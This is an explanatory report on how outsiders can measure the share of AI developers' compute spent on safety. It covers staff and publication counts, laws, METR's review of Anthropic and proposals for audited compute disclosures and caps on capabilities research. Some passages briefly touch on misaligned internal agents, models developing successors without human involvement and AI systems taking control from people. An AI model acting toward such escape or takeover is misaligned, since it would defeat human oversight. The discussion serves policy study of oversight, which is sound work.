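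The companies had declined to provide numbers, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. It counted people working on security and on protecting users' mental health as well as those working on alignment. It also included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who may not be employees.

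These choices could make the count too high, but it could also be too low, because people who work on sensitive projects may say little about them online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told the columnist it was too low, but none offered a figure. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. Google DeepMind also said people across the company contributed to safety. xAI didn't reply.

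The companies' objection is reasonable, because an engineer who spends half the week building monitoring does safety work without belonging to a safety team. But a company could address this by reporting full-time equivalents, which count two people who each spend half their time on safety as one. Without such a figure, outsiders can't tell whether the true number is 150 or 500.

The count is also out of date. In November, Anthropic announced staff transfers involving about as many people as Glass.ai had found there in March.

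Even an exact count of safety researchers wouldn't reveal safety's share of compute, because some researchers use far more compute than others. If 100 of a developer's 1,000 researchers work on safety, their share of its R&D compute depends on how much they use on average compared with the other 900.

| Compute per safety researcher, compared with other researchers | Safety share of R&D compute |
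|---|---|
| One-tenth as much | 1.1% |
| Half as much | 5.3% |
| The same | 10% |
| Twice as much | 18.2% |

The same staff could therefore be using almost any share of compute for safety that a company has published or promised. Glass.ai's percentage is even harder to convert into a share of compute, because the 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and others who do no research.

The number of people working on safety can be a poor guide to how much compute it uses, as an example in the column shows. It notes that one person was the main author of Claude's constitution, the 84-page document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, and treats this as a sign of how little the company invests in safety. Writing the constitution took one person's time and hardly any compute, but Anthropic also uses it in training, which could take a great deal. Research agents further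 weaken the link between staffing and compute, since a single researcher can now direct hundreds of them.

### Counting published research

Publications are another common substitute. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an independent analysis from January 2026, compared 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A Gemini model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis counted a publication as safety research if its safety probability rounded to one, then fitted a curve to each company's share over time.

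The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. The author found Anthropic's decline the most surprising result and concluded that the company's reputation for safety came mainly from its work around 2023. But the author acknowledged that Anthropic's safety research might not have shrunk, because the teams behind products such as Claude Code had started to publish more, which would lower the safety share by itself.

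Some of the decline has a simpler explanation. Anthropic puts many of its alignment posts on a separate blog, which the analysis didn't cover. The missing posts included studies of whether models' written reasoning is honest and the results of a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI. If Anthropic moved more of its safety work to that blog over time, its measured share would fall even if its output grew.

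Comparisons between companies are less reliable than trends within one. A paper in DeepMind's index isn't equivalent to a post on the front page of OpenAI's site, and OpenAI seems to be more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share but doesn't reflect how it divides work on Gemini. Classifying papers by title also causes errors, since a title may not reveal what a project was for. Rounding causes more, because three papers that each have a 40 percent chance of being safety research count as none, although on average about one of them would be.

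The largest bias comes from what companies keep secret. They have commercial reasons to hide methods that make models more capable and fewer reasons to hide safety results, which can help their reputation. Suppose a company finishes 100 projects, 10 of them on safety, and publishes eight of those 10. If it publishes 12 of the other 90, safety makes up 40 percent of its published projects but only 10 percent of all its projects. If it publishes 45 of the other 90, the published share is about 15 percent.

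Papers also differ in how much compute they use. The main experiment in Anthropic's study of automated alignment researchers cost $18,000. If ten safety papers each cost that much and one capabilities paper used $900,000 of compute, safety would account for 91 percent of the papers but 17 percent of the compute ($180,000 of $1.08 million).

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

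Axios' account of the method includes no indicator for safety compute, budgets or staff numbers. The reviewers relied largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, so for most companies they had no compute figure to grade. The institute could ask for one in the survey it sends each company. Five of the nine completed it, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

The published grades don't appear to measure compute. A company can earn credit for publishing interpretability research or a good monitoring policy without showing how much compute it uses for either. The panel includes several researchers with strong concerns about advanced AI, and Mistral objects that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights. These points affect how far to trust a C+, but they have little bearing on the question of compute.

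### Metrics for automated research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI is automating AI research and how that affects safety and oversight. Three of the metrics concern a company's resources.

One proposed metric is the distribution of compute, measured in arithmetic operations. A company would report how much it used for pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of models and serving customers. Chan and colleagues rate this as moderately to highly feasible because companies probably already track compute closely to manage costs. The hard part is labelling each computing job by category. Chan and colleagues suggest software that tags each job when a researcher submits it to a cluster, and Larsen and Dean propose logs that outsiders could audit.

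The seven categories don't include safety. In the example week used earlier to compare definitions, safety work in the broadest sense took 128,000 chip-hours. Only the 11,000 used for evaluations would have their own category, which would also include tests of the model's usefulness. Alignment experiments would be counted under experiments in general, behaviour training under post-training, monitoring under internal use and safeguard classifiers under serving. Chan and colleagues designed the metric for a different purpose, to detect a shift towards internal use of AI. A company that adopted it would need to label the safety work in each category before anyone could calculate a safety share.

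Another metric is the number of researchers on each team. A company's own count would be much better than Glass.ai's estimate, because it would be based on personnel records and leave out sales, legal and product staff. A widening gap in compute budgets between researchers could also show that some were getting much more out of AI than others.

The third is the capital share of R&D spending, which is the cost of R&D compute divided by all R&D costs. It shows how quickly staff counts are becoming less informative. Suppose compute makes up 80 percent of a company's R&D spending, and its safety team has 10 percent of the payroll and 2 percent of the compute. The team gets 3.6 percent of the R&D budget. If compute rises to 95 percent of spending, the same team gets 2.4 percent without losing any staff.

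Chan and colleagues also suggest measuring results. A company could test whether AI systems are improving faster at capabilities research than at safety research, or survey its safety and pre-training teams about how much AI speeds up their work. These measures would help show whether safety is keeping up, which a compute share alone can't show. But staff may misjudge their productivity, and tests cover only some of what researchers do.

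Chan and colleagues rate the compute metric as highly sensitive because it could reveal to competitors how much compute a company has and how productively it does research. They therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry totals made public. Totals would protect the companies but hide the differences between them. If one developer used 6 percent of its compute for safety and another of the same size used 1 percent, the public would see 3.5 percent. The companies would also supply the confidential figures themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that these figures might be hard to verify.

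### What the laws require

No law in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union requires a developer to publish the share of its compute that goes to safety, or to keep that share above a minimum. The laws mostly specify what a company must assess and report, and let the company decide how much compute to use.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including, as Chan and colleagues note, risks from using their models internally. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. These disclosures can show that a company tested for cyberattack capabilities,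 but not how much compute it used for the tests.

SB 53 could still make a voluntary promise enforceable. If OpenAI had put its 20 percent commitment in a framework under this law, it would have had to keep the commitment or publish a revised framework with a justification. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI spends that much on compute in about ten minutes, so the risk of embarrassment would probably be the stronger deterrent.

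New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, and it gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time, but it adds annual independent audits from 2028, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require them. An auditor checking whether a company follows its own framework would have a reason to examine safety compute only if the framework made a commitment about it.

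The EU AI Act requires more information about compute, though mainly about training. Developers of general-purpose models must document the computing resources and time they used to train a model, and its known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this information to the EU's AI Office on request but don't have to publish it. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, so its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

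The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring them to provide compute for safety. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to giving the people who manage systemic risk suitable resources, including compute, and to giving evaluation teams enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

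The code doesn't specify how much compute is adequate. Rarer behaviour takes more test runs to find, so a company could defend either a small or a large budget as adequate, depending on how rare a behaviour it thought worth finding. The wording still gives the AI Office a reason to ask how a company set its evaluation budget, whereas the state laws don't clearly provide one. But a company could give an evaluation team all the compute it needs while giving its alignment researchers very little.

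### METR's review of Anthropic

Outsiders can learn much more if a company gives them internal access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed recent example, though its purpose was to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not how Anthropic divided its compute.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators interviewed about 15 key employees. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, headcount, staff surveys, spending on AI agents over time, and training compute in many areas, according to METR's own description, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a few cases Anthropic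 withheld information it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR worked from records and interviews and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

This was enough for METR to answer some questions about compute. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, and it saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back Anthropic's capabilities work over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

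Readers can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. The redactions covered most of METR's best evidence. They included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It told readers they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

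Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" to go faster. That is a good reason to hide a training method, but a much weaker reason to hide a safety percentage, which Anthropic had already published for one week.

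Redaction didn't have to be this extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all four gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR said the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from redactions that the report points out. However, the two projects covered different subjects, and the causes of faster progress are probably more valuable to a competitor than the results of a risk assessment.

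An outsider can correct a misleading impression without publishing the evidence. In its public August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Someone with similar access to the records behind the 6 percent safety share could say whether a slightly different rule for mixed work would have changed it to 5 or 10 percent.

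METR's independence had limits. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic's compute was split between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny, a small news site and the only outlet known to have reported this, writes that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the review, before METR had reached any conclusion, but doesn't give a reason. The review's midpoint was 20 September, three days after Anthropic published its own estimate of the split, though the timing may be a coincidence.

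The check could have been difficult even with Anthropic's full cooperation. Training compute by area and headcount by team don't show which experiments were for safety, so METR would have had to get job records and classify them by a rule, or test Anthropic's own labels on a sample. McCandlish says the embedded evaluators who are due to monitor Anthropic's compute figures are separate from METR's review.

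## Proposals for audited reports of compute use

The check that Anthropic dropped from METR's review would have covered only one company, once. In November 2026, Lifland, of the research group AI Futures Project, proposed that AI developers regularly report how they divide their compute and have outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. Their main purpose is pacing, which means deliberately delaying when AI systems reach a given level of capability, so the design focuses on capabilities R&D and includes safety research mostly as part of the remainder.

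### From job logs to a published report

Larsen and Dean give the most detailed procedure, which starts with a database of every job that runs on a company's chips. Each entry records who owns the job, which type of chip it uses and how many chip-hours it takes. For a research job, the entry also identifies the code, the data and any agent that launched the job. For customer traffic, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange is later used for training. The company also stores a transcript, unless it has agreed with the customer to keep no data.

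The company then converts all the chip-hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and people sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work, with mixed projects counting as capabilities. The company also estimates its idle compute, because the jobs will add up to less than the whole fleet and an auditor otherwise couldn't tell unused chips from missing records. The company publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor verifies it.

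Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with an invented company. It uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities R&D, 19 percent for serving customers, 4 percent for safeguard classifiers and 4 percent for other R&D, while 7 percent is idle. The remaining 2 percent also serves customers, but the company trains on the results, so it counts towards capabilities. If all the other R&D were safety research, that research would take 4 percent of total compute and about 6 percent of R&D compute. The 6 percent figure happens to match Anthropic's for July, but the example isn't evidence about any real company.

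Each report would also explain the method, give the chip-conversion ratios, list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error rate. It would describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects so that readers could check the labels. These would be chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to appear. If mislabelled projects used 10 percent of the compute in that category, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one. If they used only 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent, although a year of fortnightly samples would almost certainly include some. Readers would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

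Larsen and Dean want the first reports to go into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later ones into a channel with stronger penalties, such as financial filings. They expect the risk of liability to make chief executives and boards check the numbers themselves. An SB 53 framework may be a weak place to start. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic has one framework for the law and a separate safety policy, and takes this as a sign that companies can treat the legal document as a formality.

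An auditor's independence depends partly on who pays the auditor. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes proposals the two companies made to California in October. Anthropic wants a common fund, run by the state, to pay the people who assess developers' safety claims. OpenAI wants an independent compliance audit every year, with separate technical assessments when serious risks arise. Neither proposal concerns compute reports. If compute reports were audited yearly, an auditor might not check a fortnightly report until almost a year after its publication.

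Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of December to monitor the security of their models, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Such auditors might also be able to check compute records, but the companies haven't promised that.

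### Lifland's case for checking compute

Lifland argues that nearly every pacing proposal, other than switching off the chips, needs verified records of how companies use their compute, because any pacing rule must be able to restrict the inputs to AI R&D. A limit on research compute restricts them directly, while a rule requiring safeguards restricts them when a company lacks the safeguards and has to stop training until it has them in place.

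This premise holds for rules that slow development inside a company, but many safety rules don't do that. A regulator can see whether a company has released a model without knowing anything about its chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a rule that delays releases isn't pacing, because the company's internal models can improve as fast as before. Lifland's argument therefore doesn't show that release rules need compute audits.

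The next premise is that outsiders can't verify these restrictions without checking compute, even when the restriction doesn't mention compute. For example, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes among its five principles for legislation a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to stop a model from developing its own successor without human involvement, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports. Anthropic has already adopted an experimental 14-day version, during which it doesn't use a newly trained model for research on the next one's capabilities. To confirm this, an auditor would have to know which model did each piece of internal research in those 14 days. The logs that Larsen and Dean propose would record that.

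There may be ways to verify a compute allocation without audited disclosures. In its August proposals, AI Futures Project suggested that interviews with whistleblowers, and legal protection for them, might be enough if the government imposed harsh penalties. Lifland allows for this by describing the disclosures as necessary "or at least highly desirable" for checking rules on compute allocation. The claim that they are highly desirable is easier to defend than the claim that they are necessary.

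Lifland's third premise is that the checks must cover all of a company's compute. An auditor has to confirm that the recorded chips are used as the company reports and that there are no others. How complete the inventory must be depends on the rule being enforced. If a developer had 1 million H100-equivalents and its records omitted 2 percent of them, 20,000 chips would be unaccounted for. At a quarter of their rated speed, those chips would take nearly eight months to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which SB 53 starts to apply. The gap would matter much more for a limit on research, since 20,000 chips can run many experiments, than for a ban on training runs a hundred times larger.

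Outside estimates of how many chips a developer has are far too rough for an inventory, but if the developer rents its chips, an auditor could check its records against its cloud providers' bills. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the few features of AI development that outsiders can verify now or in the near future.

Delaying large training runs isn't enough, according to the same argument, because researchers keep finding better algorithms while a run waits. The unused improvements accumulate as what Lifland calls a software overhang. If algorithms became twice as efficient during a one-year delay, the postponed run would start with the equivalent of twice as much compute. Progress could then come in a sudden burst, and a rival might steal the improvements before their inventor had used them. Slowing software progress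 requires limiting experiments, which are hard to count without a record of every job.

Lifland has "medium" confidence in all these arguments. They support keeping compute records if governments or companies decide to pace AI development, but they don't establish that anyone should pace it.

### A 15 percent cap on capabilities

Larsen and Dean want pacing to start in January 2027. They propose that a developer should then use no more than 15 percent of its compute for capabilities R&D and shift the rest to customers and safety research. In their illustration, they apply a looser limit of 20 percent to the same invented company.

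| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic used for training | 2% | about 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

About 70 percent of the compute taken from capabilities goes to customers and only about 15 percent to other R&D. Still, if all of that other R&D is safety research, safety's share of R&D compute rises from 6 to 37 percent. The share grows about sixfold, although safety compute grows less than threefold, because total R&D compute shrinks by more than half. A company under the cap could therefore report a much larger safety share without a comparable increase in safety experiments.

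Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the 15 percent cap would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. The term refers to a period in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. The estimate assumes that such a period will come soon enough for a cap in January 2027 to affect it, that companies comply, and that progress depends heavily on the compute they would give up.

The formula that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic's research implies that cutting capabilities compute from 66 to 15 percent of the total, with the same labour, would slow research to about half its speed, so a year's progress would take about 23 months. But the cap would also cover the agents that do capabilities research. If agents did all the work and their number fell in proportion to compute, research would run at 23 percent of its former speed, and the same progress would take more than four years.

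As the fleet grew, however, the cap would slow progress less and less in absolute terms unless regulators lowered it, because it limits a share of compute and not an amount. Anthropic's compute spending rose 3.8-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, 15 percent of its compute budget would be worth as much after 13 months as 66 percent was at the start.

People also disagree about whether there will be an intelligence explosion to delay. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises the arguments. Ramez Naam, a sceptic, holds that AI still automates only short pieces of the research process and that each further speedup will take much more compute and money. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude from an economic model that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The arguments for an explosion include METR's finding that AI has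 already accelerated Anthropic's progress and Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved very suddenly. If the sceptics are right, the cap would still slow ordinary progress, but it would do less to reduce danger.

Even on their own assumptions, Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too little time to prevent AI systems from taking control from people. They want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. The cap would reduce the software overhang, but if governments failed and the cap ended, companies could quickly move chips back from customers to research. AI Futures Project acknowledged a similar danger in August, warning that compute held back under an international agreement could cause very fast progress if the agreement collapsed.

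### Waiting for a risk threshold

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposed a conditional form of pacing in response to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. IFP would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and at what level. The government would encourage a company to move resources away from that research only if the company crossed such a threshold. The resources could go to serving customers, new applications, safety research or society's defences against misuse.

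IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to draft guidelines on the thresholds and on how to divide resources between capabilities research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. The guidelines would also cover how to move researchers and compute while keeping the companies commercially viable. IFP doesn't name a percentage itself, and it doesn't think AI research is automated enough yet to justify carrying out such a plan.

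The argument for waiting is that pacing has downsides. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the IFP report, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh them, so they look for measures whose downsides are small even if the risks never appear. A threshold also lets people who disagree about how fast AI will progress agree on a policy, because those who expect slow progress expect the threshold never to be reached.

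A threshold works only if someone notices when a company crosses it, and IFP warns that an acceleration could come quickly and with little warning. IFP wants companies to voluntarily publish how they split compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning, other later training, research outside training, and serving customers. It opposes requiring this by law and suggests that employees and industry bodies press companies to do it instead. The categories don't separate out safety research, so a company that followed the advice in full wouldn't reveal what share of its compute goes to safety.

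*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a mandatory alternative from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, under which companies would have to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This is narrower than disclosing all compute use, but a legal requirement would apply to companies that ignored a voluntary norm.

In August, AI Futures Project conceded that a constant limit on research compute adds most of its extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak. The time would be more useful later, when the risks are greater and the systems can help more with safety research. A conditional rule based on measured risk could slow companies at the right moment, but it would depend on assessors' judgement, which companies would try to influence. A rule based on a share of compute is less precise but leaves less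 room for dispute.

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, combines a threshold with a number. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises a model's performance on many tests. The strongest public model in late October, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. Under ptd's proposal, companies would promise 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205, and more after that. The percentage comes from nuclear power plants, where safety takes 20 to 30 percent of capital costs at the lower end. That is a loose analogy, and ptd calls the proposal obviously not enough but more likely to happen than a strict cap.

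| Proposal | When it applies | Requirement | Who would check compute use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Once AI fully automates software engineering, in its modelling | For example, at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety | Auditors inside the company |
| Larsen and Dean, November 2026 | From January 2027 | At most 15% for capabilities R&D | Independent auditor of regular reports |
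| IFP, August 2026 | After a risk threshold | No fixed share | No required check; companies publish voluntarily |
| ptd, November 2026 | At 205 on the ECI | At least 25% for safety, rising later | Not central to the proposal |

### Objections and replies

Companies are likely to object first that the reports would expose trade secrets. A change in the split could show competitors that a large training run had started. IFP replies that the public interest in companies' automated research outweighs commercial sensitivity, although it would let companies withhold particular breakthroughs. Percentages also reveal less than totals. Lifland considers public release desirable but less essential than the audit.

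The audit may be the harder problem, because the auditor would have to see records of research code and data, which companies guard most closely. thezvi observes that AI companies promised embedded evaluators the same access as employees and then withheld some of it to protect intellectual property. An auditor with the same limits might be able to confirm how many chip-hours a research team used but not what the work was for.

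Audits raise a privacy concern for customers because the logs would include many of their conversations. To check the share of compute used to serve customers, an auditor needs account records and token counts more often than the conversations themselves. When the conversations must be read, AI Futures Project suggests using AI auditors and wiping their memory afterwards. If a customer's agreement forbids keeping data, there would be no transcripts to read, which protects the customer but leaves the auditor with less evidence about the compute used to serve them.

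Auditing costs little compared with compute. If a company needed 50 full-time auditors at $500,000 a year each, it would pay $25 million a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annual compute bill at its third-quarter 2026 rate. A cap would cost much more. It would leave the hypothetical company with 2.7 times as much compute for its customers, and a developer with unmet demand could sell some of that immediately. But the developer would probably have to cut prices to sell all of it, and its next model would arrive later.

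Larsen and Dean's strict rule would settle many cases, but companies and auditors would still dispute how to classify some mixed projects. Even if everyone agreed on the labels, a cap would slow a company's progress by less than its compute share suggests, because the company would keep its most productive projects and drop the rest. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that some uses of compute improve a model much more than others, and that training models to reason often gives larger gains per unit of compute than other late-stage training. In August, AI Futures Project proposed measuring models' capabilities directly and adjusting the compute limits to match.

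A company would also have strong reasons to mislead an auditor once the reports restricted its work. thezvi similarly doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. Larsen and Dean agree that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have such an incentive to mislead, but they think additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

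If that means 6 percent of all compute, an auditor could confirm that a company had slowed down substantially but not whether it had doubled its safety research. A company that reported 15 percent for capabilities might really be using 21 percent, which would still be far below the 66 percent in the example. But the same error would be larger than the example's entire 4 percent for non-capabilities R&D.

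Antitrust law is another obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce or develop. A company takes little legal risk by publishing its own compute split, but competitors who exchange detailed plans can violate antitrust law even without agreeing on a limit. A joint promise to keep capabilities R&D below 15 percent of compute would be much riskier. The companies could argue that the cap gives customers more compute, and their opponents could answer that it delays better products. A cap imposed by law would largely avoid the problem. AI Futures Project thinks coordination between companies might be enough for some of its August proposals, and those would face the most antitrust risk.

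Companies also hesitate to slow down while their rivals don't. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that a developer can lose customers, investors and researchers with each week of delay. OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Audited reports could help because a company could promise to stay under a limit as long as its rivals' reports showed that they did too. They wouldn't help with a rival that refused to report.

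Chinese developers are the rivals least likely to join. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind the US frontier, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from US models and methods. It cites an IFP estimate that the leading US developers have about 16 times as much compute, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. If US developers cut the share of their compute used for capabilities from 66 to 15 percent and Chinese developers changed nothing, the US advantage in research compute would shrink from 16-fold to 3.6-fold. On the same scale, that would give a lead of about six months, which copying would reduce further. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate it. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if US development stopped completely.

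Bringing China into the scheme would require checks that neither government could easily defeat. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that states' ability to reach an agreement may depend on whether they can verify it. IFP recommends that government and industry build test sites and a fully verifiable data centre to develop verification tools. The tools aren't ready yet, according to David (in Somerville)'s *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and using inspectors and satellites to confirm it.
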